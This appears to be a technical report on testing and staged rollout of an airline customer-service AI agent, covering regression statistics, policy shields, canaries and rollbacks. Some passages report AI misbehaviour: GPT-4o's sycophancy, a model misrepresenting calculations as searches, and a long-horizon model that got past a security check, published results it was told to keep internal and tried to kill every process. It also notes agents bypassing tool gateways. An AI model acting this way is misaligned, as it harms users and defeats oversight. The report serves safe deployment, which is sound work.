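This calculation applies to a single case, not to the average of a whole pack, because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose half the cases pass every time and the other half pass 60% of the time. The average is again 80%, but the agent will pass about 54% of the cases five times in a row. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found the same pattern with real agents. One coding agent solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Raising that figure to the fifth power gives 10%, but the agent would solve an estimated 49.1% of tasks five times out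 of five.

One study ran every task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, ten times for each setup, for a total of 60,000 runs. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same setup. The variation remained at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next token. On a different set of tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs, even after excluding runs that failed a minimum standard.

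Repeating every case enough times can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate on one case takes about 100 runs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A pack of 50 cases would then need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, one release check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 100-run estimate fits a drop from a known pass rate of 90% to 80%. If the airline also has to measure the old version's pass rate, it needs more than 200 runs of each version per case.

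Customer-service tests can be far cheaper. Yadav paid $3.17 to run 1,120 airline conversations with the model's reasoning switched off. That included the simulated customers and the grading. At that rate, 5,000 runs would cost about $14.

The airline can also stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's own tests. Bhardwaj's system returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". The "inconclusive" verdict is useful because a small number of runs often isn't enough to tell whether the new version passes. When that happens, the airline has to decide whether to pay for more runs or hold the release.

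### Comparing two versions

Suppose the airline runs 200 cases on its old and new versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 181 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 8 |

The pass rate has fallen from 94.5% to 92%. The 189 cases with the same result under both versions don't show which version is better, so the comparison depends on the 11 that changed. If the versions are equally good, each of these cases was as likely to change in one direction as the other. The question is then how often 11 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3:

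p = 2 × (165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 = 0.23

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get 8, 9, 10 or 11 heads, and the 2 covers equally uneven results in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a regression, but it doesn't show that the versions are equally good. With 10 new failures and 1 new pass, p would be 0.01.

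The statistical test doesn't account for what the eight new failures have in common. If all eight involve customers with travel insurance, the airline probably has a real fault to fix, whatever the p-value. Somebody should read the traces before deciding.

If each case runs five times, the airline should compare each case's success rate rather than treat the 1,000 runs as separate cases, because five runs of one difficult case provide much less information than one run of each of five cases.

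The airline can also create a false regression by choosing only cases that passed before. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that selects fast tasks that passed before and lists those that now fail. Suppose 200 cases each have a 95% chance of passing, and all 200 passed last time. If the airline runs the same version again, about ten will fail. None can newly pass, so the paired test gives p = 0.002 even though the system hasn't changed. To avoid this, the airline should choose the cases first and then do new runs of both versions.

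Gretz and colleagues say that a release check must separate true regressions from ordinary variation between runs, but their main results don't measure how well the tool does this. That variation can be large. When they repeated 40 tasks from one benchmark, the agent read about five times as much text in the most variable runs as in the original runs. Their paper doesn't cover safety tests.

### Forbidden actions

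The airline should mark outcomes such as a refund to a stranger as forbidden and stop the release if a test produces even one. If that refund were averaged with 199 good results, it would lower the pass rate by only half a percentage point. The airline doesn't need a significance test, because one run is enough to prove that the system can make such a refund. If a language model graded the run, a person should check that the violation was real before the airline stops the release.

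A clean result proves much less, because an agent that commits no violations in n independent runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, or up to about 100 wrong payments in 10,000 refunds. After five clean runs, the limit is about 45% (the 3/n rule overestimates it when there are so few runs).

Testing the shield separately is much more efficient because the airline can send it the forbidden call directly, without waiting for the model to propose it. An exact rule always makes the same decision given the same call and records, so one run is enough, though it covers only that call.

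In a test of the whole system, the agent may propose a $600 refund, which the shield blocks, and then correctly refund $420. The case passes because no forbidden refund took effect, but the airline should still count the blocked proposal. If such proposals rise from 2% of runs to 20%, the new version depends much more on the shield, and any gap in the rules becomes more dangerous.

### Faults that an average hides

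Yadav also used the seven faults to test whether a pack can detect a damaged agent. The study compared 50 hand-written tau2-bench airline tasks with 90 cases that a model generated from the policy. A pack counted as detecting a fault if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the drop was statistically significant. The generated cases detected only the forced transfers, and the hand-written tasks detected none of the faults.

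One fault removed the tool for cancelling reservations. All three hand-written tasks that needed the tool, and that the undamaged agent had passed, failed. Yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 because of random changes in other tasks.

The size of the pack had made this fault almost impossible to detect from the average. A fault can directly affect only the cases that involve the damaged part, so the largest drop it can cause is

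largest drop = cases that involve the part and pass now / all cases

Here that was 3/50, or 6 points, well below the 10-point threshold. If 4 of the airline's 200 cases involve the daily cap, losing the cap completely would lower the pass rate by at most 2 points. The airline should therefore report results for each rule and tool as well as for the whole pack.

On the seven hand-written tasks that involved the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 43 points. Yadav later ran each task three more times with each agent. The damaged agent passed none of its 21 runs, but the undamaged agent passed only three, all on the same task. The damaged agent did lack the tool, but two of the undamaged agent's three original passes had been lucky.

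Another fault deleted the clause that lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. None of the 90 generated cases covered that clause, so rerunning them couldn't have revealed the deletion. On the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the clause, the agent did better after the deletion because it had been applying the clause too strictly. This was a small pilot with one example of each fault, and the same model played the agent, the customer and the judge.

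### Deleting a rule from the shield

The airline can run a mutation test on its own pack by removing one rule from a copy of the shield. At least one case should then fail.

Runs of the whole system aren't enough for this test. A good model may never propose the forbidden refund, so the case will pass with or without the rule. The pack should send a call like one of these directly to the shield:

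| Rule deleted | Call that should now get through, so that a case fails |
|---|---|
| R1 | cancel B17 with no flown check in the trace |
| R2 | refund $600 on the $420 booking |
| R3 | refund $420 to a customer who has already received $700 today |
| R4 | send a passport number to an unapproved address |

Each call should break only one rule. A $1,200 refund would be a poor test of R2, because the $1,000 daily cap would block it even if someone deleted R2. R5 needs a test of the whole run because the shield can't enforce it.

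*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) builds regression tests from six recorded incidents. In one incident, an agent used an order number as the refund amount. The system replays the model's recorded request but runs the current tool and its guard. If it also replayed the tool's old result, the test would return the same wrong refund whatever the guard did.

They then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, and their tests detected 51. Another 110 could not be detected from the recordings, often because the recorded call never reached the changed code. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let a recorded unsafe action through. The researchers built all six incidents themselves and simulated the model, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how many real faults it would find.

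Some of the undetected changes altered a limit slightly, for example from "more than" to "at least". If that happened to R2, the shield would block a refund of exactly $420 but would treat the recorded $600 refund as before. The pack therefore needs permitted calls at the limit as well as forbidden calls just above it. *Ajar* (2026) generates such calls automatically by changing one argument at a time, but misses faults that appear only when several arguments change together.

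A test can also fail to reach the situation where a rule matters. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 225 artificial faults that had escaped a checker in a toy system. No rule covered 119 of them. For another 86, a rule existed but the tests never put the tool in a state that revealed the fault. The airline would fix the first problem by adding a rule and the second by adding a test case.

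The pack should report a rule as untested if no case reaches it. Yu and colleagues do this when they replay old conversations to find rules that block too much. They gave no verdict on the confirmation rule for compensation certificates because no successful run had issued a certificate.

### Unknown failures, tuning and stale cases

A pack covers only failures that somebody has seen or imagined, and passing it doesn't show that the agent is safe with every customer. Linking each case to a policy clause makes some gaps visible before release. Red-teaming can find others, and replaying sampled real conversations can reveal requests the pack lacks. But developers have no agreed way to tell when a pack is complete, and Huo and colleagues found that developers rely on judgments specific to each project.

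Developers may also tune the system to the tests. If they edit the prompt until all 200 cases pass, the agent may handle those cases and little else. For a known incident this is partly the purpose, since the airline wants that failure fixed, but the pass rate is then no longer a fair estimate of how the agent will treat new customers. The airline can keep some cases hidden from the developers and use them only for release decisions. It can also vary the names, amounts and wording between runs. Once developers have used a hidden case to fix a fault, it should join the visible ones, and somebody should write a replacement.

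Cases go stale when the policy, the tools or customers' behaviour changes. If the airline starts allowing refunds to gift cards, a case that forbids every destination except the original card will fail a correct agent. Each case should list the policy clause and version it depends on, so that the airline can review the case when the clause changes. Someone other than the developer of the new version should approve any change to an expected result, because a developer could easily hide a failure by editing the test. When the pack changes, the airline also has to run the old version of the agent on the new pack. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the agent or the tests.

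Some test cases are wrong from the start. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed faulty grading and unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The same model failed a tau2-bench task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. An airline might not welcome that solution, so it would have to decide whether to close the loophole in its policy or change the test to accept it.

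## Staged rollouts: widening use step by step

Customers will make requests that the regression pack doesn't include, so the first real use of a new version is also a test. In a staged rollout, the airline starts with limited use of the new version and decides after each stage whether to expand it, hold it at the same level or return to the old version.

The airline has to release and restore the whole system, not just the model. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a release has to track. If the airline restored last month's prompt but kept this month's tools, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

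### From recorded conversations to every customer

A cautious rollout might have five stages:

| Stage | What the new version works on | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | recorded conversations | nothing |
| Shadow mode | live conversations, while the old version answers | nothing |
| Internal use | requests from the airline's own employees | employees' bookings |
| Canary | a small share of customers | real bookings and money |
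| Wider release | 10%, then 50%, then all customers | real bookings and money |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for systems trained by trial and error. It adds that developers should test the monitoring and the rollback before full deployment.

In shadow mode, the new version receives each customer's message and the harness records the call the new version proposes, but only the old version's calls take effect. Zhou suggests shadow mode for high-risk uses in clinical software. The new version can still look up real bookings, because lookups change nothing, but the harness has to simulate its refunds. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) likewise recommends real queries and simulated actions when replaying incidents for agents that manage computer networks.

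Shadow mode becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on. Suppose the old version asks for a booking number, but the new one would have asked why the customer wants to cancel. The customer answers the old version's question, so the conversation is no longer one the new version would have had. The airline can compare the two versions' next steps, but it needs a live trial to find out how customers respond to the new one.

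Employees can join such a trial first. They will describe problems in detail, but they are poor substitutes for customers because they know the policy and have little reason to lie about what they paid.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The best evidence on replay comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). The researchers take recent conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then grade real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

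The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the forecasts with simpler methods. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these, while tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble predicted only 7.

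For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Its forecast was still the closer one in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, so these weren't strictly pre-release forecasts, but nobody on the team had yet seen the results used to check them.

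The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between simulated and real environments. An airline that relied on one forecast like this could badly underestimate how often a fault occurs.

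Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

An agent's tools complicate replay, because an unreleased model could do damage if its calls ran on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' results. A judge comparing real and simulated runs at first mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The airline would have an easier job, since it could run the four tools on a copy of its booking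 system.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It can also miss faults that appear only in situations the old model never reached, or in situations customers create once they learn what the new version can do.

### Widening permissions as well as use

A small rollout of an agent can mean few customers, few permissions or both. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that limiting the agent to a small share of traffic may be enough if it only summarises documents, but that shadow mode or human approval is more suitable than immediate live execution if it changes records.

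The airline might therefore proceed like this:

| Stage | Share of customers | Largest refund without approval | Daily total without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | none | none |
| 2 | 1% | $100 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 1% | $500 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10% | $500 | $100,000 |

The daily total limits the loss even from a fault that nobody foresaw. If every unapproved refund in stage 2 went to the wrong account and staff took two days to notice, the airline would lose at most $4,000, provided the shield enforced the limit.

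Each step in the table changes either the permissions or the share of customers, but not both, so the airline can tell which change caused a new problem. The airline can also grant permissions in order of how easily staff can undo a mistake. Seat changes are usually easy to reverse, so the agent could make them on its own while an employee still approved its refunds.

Good results while employees approve each refund don't prove that the agent is ready to work without approval, because the employees may have caught its mistakes. The airline should count the refunds they reject, since these would have gone out in the next stage. If employees approve everything without reading it, the count will be close to zero even if the agent makes many mistakes.

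### How much use a stage needs

Suppose a fault sends a refund to the wrong person in a fraction p of sessions. The chance that one session is free of the fault is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent sessions all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to be 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

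because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same calculation gives the 3/n limit for clean test runs. A fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions thus needs about 30,000 sessions. If the airline has 50,000 sessions a day, the size of the canary determines how long that takes:

| Share of sessions | Sessions per day | Days to reach 30,000 | Average wrong refunds per day |
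|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 60 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.6 | 5 |

In all three cases, 30,000 sessions contain three wrong refunds on average. Finding the fault takes as many sessions in a small canary as in a full release, but the canary gives staff time to react. If the airline learns of a wrong refund two days after it happens, a full release will have produced about ten more by then, while a 1% canary will probably have produced none.

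A short canary is likely to find only common faults. A one-day canary at 5% covers 2,500 sessions and would have a 78% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions.

These figures assume that staff notice every wrong refund. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the airline needs about 3/(p × d) sessions. If they notice half, the 1% canary would take 120 days.

It takes longer still if one case isn't enough to attract attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that, in their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations, they would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, they could therefore expect to find only kinds that occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. If one appearance of a single kind had been enough, the limit would have been about 1 in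 233,000.

The formula applies only to sessions that represent the use the airline cares about. Passing 30,000 hand-written tests doesn't show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 customers will meet a fault in the new version, because customers didn't choose the tests. One failure in 200 deliberately difficult cases doesn't mean that 0.5% of customers will have a problem, either. A canary made up of volunteers, or run only in a quiet week, has the same weakness.

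The count also has to restart when the system changes. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, each version changed during a canary should count as a new candidate unless the developers have separately justified continuous updates. An airline that released a new prompt every week would never complete a 60-day canary. For rare faults, it would have to rely more on direct tests of the shield and limits on what each session can do.

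### Looking at the results every day

Staff will want to check a canary daily, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose both versions are equally good and the airline stops the rollout if a standard test gives a p-value below 0.05. The chance of stopping by mistake is 5% with one test at the end, but about 19% with ten evenly spaced tests, each using all the data so far, because every test can raise a false alarm.

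A sequential test allows for this. Say customers complain about the old version in 1 of 1,000 sessions, and the airline wants to detect a doubling of that rate. After each session, it updates a ratio that compares how well the two rates explain the data:

ratio = (0.002/0.001)ᵏ × (0.998/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n is the number of sessions and k the number with a complaint. Each complaint doubles the ratio, and each session without one reduces it by about 0.1%. The airline stops if the ratio ever reaches 20:

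| Day of a 1% canary | Sessions | Complaints expected at the old rate | Complaints that stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10 | 19 |

If the complaint rate hasn't changed, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play. The airline can therefore check after every session and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

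The calculation would go wrong if a storm cancelled hundreds of flights and complaints rose for both versions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises this problem for models whose data change over time, since the comparison period may be unusual. The airline can avoid this problem by assigning customers to the two versions at random and comparing the versions over the same days. If the canary handles 1% of sessions and is no worse than the old version, it should receive about 1% of the complaints, even during the storm.

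One confirmed refund to a stranger is enough to stop a canary, as it is in testing. Without one, the airline still needs to complete the planned number of sessions before it widens the release, because ten days of a 1% canary with no such refund can't rule out a fault in 1 of every 1,700 sessions.

### Go on, hold or go back

The airline should write down its decision rules before the canary starts. Otherwise, people who have worked on the new version for months may find reasons to ignore a bad result. The rules might look like this:

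| Measure | Go on | Hold | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong person | none in 30,000 sessions | one suspected | one confirmed |
| Complaints | ratio below 20 throughout | planned sessions not finished | ratio reaches 20 |
| Sessions with a blocked refund | under 2% | 2% to 10% | over 10% |

In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), a release proceeds only if all three sets of tests return "go on". A single "go back" blocks it, and any other result goes to a person. The airline can combine its measures the same way. It also has to name someone with the authority to stop the canary, including at night.

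Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, applied rules of this kind to a marketing assistant that had no outside users yet. An automated test suite measured five things, and the system had to reach a threshold on each:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% |
| Context kept across a conversation | at least 90% |
| Response time, for 95% of tests | under 15 seconds |
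| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers that cite evidence where needed | at least 80% |

A version that met all five thresholds could proceed. If any score fell below 70% of its threshold, the result was "rollback", which here meant rejecting the version before release. Any other result put the version on hold.

In 38 runs over four weeks, the rules led to 36 decisions to proceed, no holds and 2 rollbacks. The rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Both versions would have passed without the evidence measure.

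The study shows that this kind of check can catch a severe fault, but gives little evidence about smaller ones. The thresholds were lenient. Pilot runs had completed about 92–95% of tasks, but a fall to 81% would still have passed. A version could also pass while failing one safety test in twenty, which would be far too many if the failures included payments to strangers. The system had no outside users, so nobody could check whether the 36 accepted versions worked well for customers.

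Two people also judged 60 of the test cases without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases, but one agreed with the automatic check on only 67% and the other on 63%, both close to chance. This is partly because 16 of the 20 cases the check had failed were too slow, which a reader can't see in the text. But a language model that judged the same cases also rejected 9 of the 40 the check had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

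The decision program needs its own tests. The paper's pseudocode treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time, so it would reject a version for being fast. The reported results show that the program actually used didn't have this error.

### A trial that measured the wrong thing

Fixed rules for widening a rollout don't help if the metrics miss the fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

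OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The offline test results generally looked good, and in a small trial, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over the testers' impressions.

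The trial used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added a reward based on those ratings to the update's training, and thinks this may have contributed to the sycophancy. The trial was therefore partly measuring what the training had encouraged, so a larger or longer trial with the same measures might well have produced the same result.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

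Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the trial results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

GPT-4o was a chat model in this case, not an agent that used tools to pay refunds or change bookings, but an airline could make the same mistake with such an agent. An agent that refunded $600 on a $420 booking would probably raise customer satisfaction and reduce complaints. During the canary, the airline therefore has to compare refunds with payment records as well as ask customers what they think.

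### Testing a new rule without blocking

A new shield rule can also cause harm by blocking permitted actions. In log-only mode, which is shadow mode for a policy rule, the airline runs the rule on real traffic and records which calls it would have blocked, but lets them through. Replaying recorded conversations is a similar test, but log-only mode also covers requests that customers have only just started to make.

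Suppose the airline wants to block refunds to expired cards. In the first week of logging, the rule flags 400 refunds. Staff read a random 100 and find that 70 of the refunds were proper, because the bank had replaced the card and would have forwarded the money. Enforcing the rule would have stopped about 280 proper refunds that week. The airline can correct the rule and log again before it blocks any refunds.

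When a rule that keeps a running total only flags actions, it can flag some that it would allow if it were blocking. Suppose a customer has already received $700 under R3, the $1,000 daily cap. The agent refunds another $420, which the rule flags but doesn't stop, so her recorded total becomes $1,120. If she then asks for a proper refund of $200, the rule flags that too. Had the rule blocked the $420, her total would still be $700 and the $200 would pass. To predict the rule's effect correctly, the airline has to keep a second total that leaves out refunds the rule would have blocked.

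Even then, the log can't show what the agent would have done after a block. So once the logged blocks look right, the airline should enforce the rule for a small share of sessions and measure how many tasks still succeed.

Log-only mode gives no protection, so if the new rule replaces an old one, the old rule should stay in force during the trial. If the rule responds to an attack already under way, the airline may have to start blocking immediately and correct false blocks later.

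### What going back can't undo

Restoring the old version stops new mistakes, but it doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore calls for separate procedures to compensate for them:

| Action | What staff can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wrong cancellation | reinstate the booking, if nobody has taken the seat |
| Refund to the wrong account | ask the bank or the recipient to return it |
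| Personal data sent to a stranger | warn the passenger and ask the recipient to delete it |

To do any of this, staff must know which customers the new version served. The airline should label every tool call with the version that made it, so that staff can find all the refunds from a faulty canary. Staff should also check conversations that are still open after a rollback. If the new version promised a customer $600 just before the rollback, that promise will still be in the chat, and the old version may act on it.

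If the airline queues each refund for a day during the canary, a rollback can also cancel the refunds that haven't gone out yet.

The longer a rollback takes, the more actions need repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends specifying in advance what triggers a rollback, which data will reveal the problem, what action to take and the time limit for that action. The airline can rehearse this by deliberately introducing a fault into a test copy and timing the response. If a rollback takes 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, a 1% canary handles another 500 sessions in that time, and a full release handles 50,000.

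Once a stranger has read a passport number, no delay or rollback can make it private again. The airline should therefore keep requiring human approval for messages to unapproved addresses long after it lets the agent pay small refunds by itself.

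## How the controls work together, and where they fail together

The specification, the plan check, the shield and the test cases all derive from the airline's written policy, so a change to that policy affects every control. Each control can catch mistakes that an earlier one missed, but if someone misreads the policy, the same mistake may pass several controls.

### The airline raises its refund limit

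The airline's daily refund cap (R3) is $1,000 per customer, and families who cancel several seats often exceed it. The airline raises the cap to $1,500, but once a customer's refunds for the day pass $1,000, the agent may refund only payments that are at least seven days old, because a newer payment may still fail.

An engineer writes two rules for a shield that allows a call only if some rule permits it and none forbids it:

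- Permit a refund if it keeps the customer's total for the day at or below $1,500.
- Forbid a refund if it takes that total above $1,000 and the payment is less than seven days old.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a similar example in which one rule permits refunds under $500 and another, for emergencies, forbids all refunds.

The engineer edits a copy of the rules. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes the same practice, in which the old policy stays in force if the changed copy fails at any stage of release.

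The plan check also has to change. `look_up_booking` must now return the payment date as well as the amount, so the engineer adds the date to the tool's contract. The plan check can't establish whether the customer's total will pass $1,000, because the total may change before the refund. The shield has to make that comparison. Every plan must now include a path for a refused refund, and that path must end with a transfer to an employee.

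The regression pack gets new cases on both sides of each limit:

| Already refunded today | New refund | Age of payment | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $420 | 30 days | allow |
| $700 | $420 | 7 days | allow |
| $700 | $420 | 6 days | block |
| $580 | $420 | 6 days | allow, because the total is exactly $1,000 |
| $1,080 | $420 | 30 days | allow, because the total is exactly $1,500 |
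| $1,081 | $420 | 30 days | block |

Under the old cap, the shield had to block the refund in the top row, so a second person approves the changed result. The new version passes every case.

Next, the airline runs both rules in log-only mode for two weeks while the old cap stays in force. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a counter that shows how many decisions each new rule would have changed. Suppose the permit rule would have changed 240 decisions, all of them refunds that the old cap blocked, and the forbid rule would have changed none.

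The zero is misleading because the airline is about to remove the old cap, which already blocks every refund above $1,000. According to AWS, a sustained zero means that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. That is true if the airline adds the forbid rule and keeps the old cap. But AWS compares each log-only rule with the active rules and ignores the other log-only rules, so the count leaves out the refunds that the forbid rule will block once the cap is gone. Another counter shows that the forbid rule matched 40 refunds, but nobody reads that counter.

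The airline then enforces the new rules for 10% of customers. One of them paid $1,200 for her ticket two months ago and a non-refundable $30 seat fee yesterday. The booking record gives only the date of the latest payment, so the shield treats the $1,200 as one day old and blocks her refund. The agent has already cancelled her flight, so she has no seat and must wait for an employee to pay the refund by hand. The test cases didn't reveal the fault because every booking in them had a single payment.

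Staff hold the canary, and the engineer makes two corrections. The lookup now returns the date of the ticket payment, and the plan now has the agent check whether the shield would allow the refund before cancelling anything. The regression pack gains two cases. The shield must allow a refund when the ticket payment is old and a fee is recent, and block one when a deposit is old and the ticket payment is recent. The corrected version then goes through the tests, the log-only period and the canary again. This time, staff read the refunds that the forbid rule matches.

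| Stage | What it hands on |
|---|---|
| Specification | two exact rules, each with the policy sentence it came from |
| Plan check | plans with a path for a refused refund, and a comparison for the shield to make |
| Regression pack | a numbered version that passes every known case |
| Log-only period | a list of decisions for staff to read |
| Canary | real blocks and complaints, with their traces |
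| Correction | new test cases for the next version |

These handovers depend on good records. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the identity of the old and new versions, when the canary ran, how much use it had, its measurements and alerts, the reason for any rollback, and any steps to compensate for harm.

### OpenAI's paused model

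OpenAI went through a similar cycle with a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. The company's own account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), gives no figures for incidents, sessions or false alarms.

OpenAI began with limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model then behaved in ways that the pre-release tests hadn't revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it got past a security check and published its results outside the company, although it had been told to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the publication, but other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it.

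The company also found series of steps that looked acceptable one at a time but led to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at remembering them during long runs. A new monitor reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

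Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. If OpenAI based the rating on the actual outcome, it may understate the harm the command could have done. Some of the improvement could also be luck, because the model doesn't repeat the same actions in every replay.

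OpenAI then restored limited access, and on July 20 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Its account is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that controls outside the model work, because OpenAI retrained the model and added the monitor during the same pause.

### Five premises

The main argument for these controls is that they keep a system safe even if the model errs. For the airline, that conclusion needs five premises:

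1. Every consequential action passes the shield.
2. The rules cover what matters.
3. The facts that the rules use are true.
4. A blocked agent leaves its task in an acceptable state.
5. The version in use is the one the airline tested, and it works in conditions like the tests.

If the first three are true, no harmful action takes effect, whatever the model proposes. But a half-finished task can still hurt a customer, and a guarantee for last month's version may not apply to today's.

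### Does every action pass the shield?

AWS offers a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call its rules don't permit. AWS says this protection applies to traffic routed through the gateway. An agent that can run code could bypass it, and OpenAI's experience adds to this concern, because a persistent model is more likely to find a gap that earlier models never reached.

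The airline can respond by limiting its agent to the four tools and a way to send messages. The messages must pass the shield too, because promising a customer $600 has consequences even if the agent never calls `refund`. This works less well for a coding agent, which can do little without a shell.

The shield can also receive a forbidden call and fail to block it. AWS has a setting that puts a whole set of rules into log-only mode, so that even rules marked as active block nothing. The airline can detect such a misconfiguration by regularly sending the live shield a forbidden refund for a dummy booking and raising an alarm if the shield allows it.

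### Do the rules cover what matters?

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, and He and colleagues were still adding missing rules while they audited Soteria's results. Rules may also fail when an agent's work moves into a new area. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that search proposed actions for dangerous patterns. The rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in two collections that developers had used to tune or patch them, and 52.9% in a third that covered areas the rules didn't target, such as cloud computing.

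The best way to handle a missing rule is to block whatever no rule permits, as LeanGuard does. If nobody writes a rule for a new tool, the agent can't use it, and somebody will notice that quickly. A forgotten condition is more dangerous, because the rule still permits the call. If the rule for refunds doesn't mention the destination, the shield will allow a refund to a stranger's card.

The airline can also write rules for harmful sequences of calls it foresees and use a session monitor for others. But a monitor that has to predict whether a session will become harmful can't give the same guarantee as an exact rule, so this premise remains the hardest to establish.

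### Are the facts true?

When the shield blocked the $1,200 refund, it applied its rule correctly to the wrong date. An attacker can cause a similar error by planting a false value where the agent will read it.

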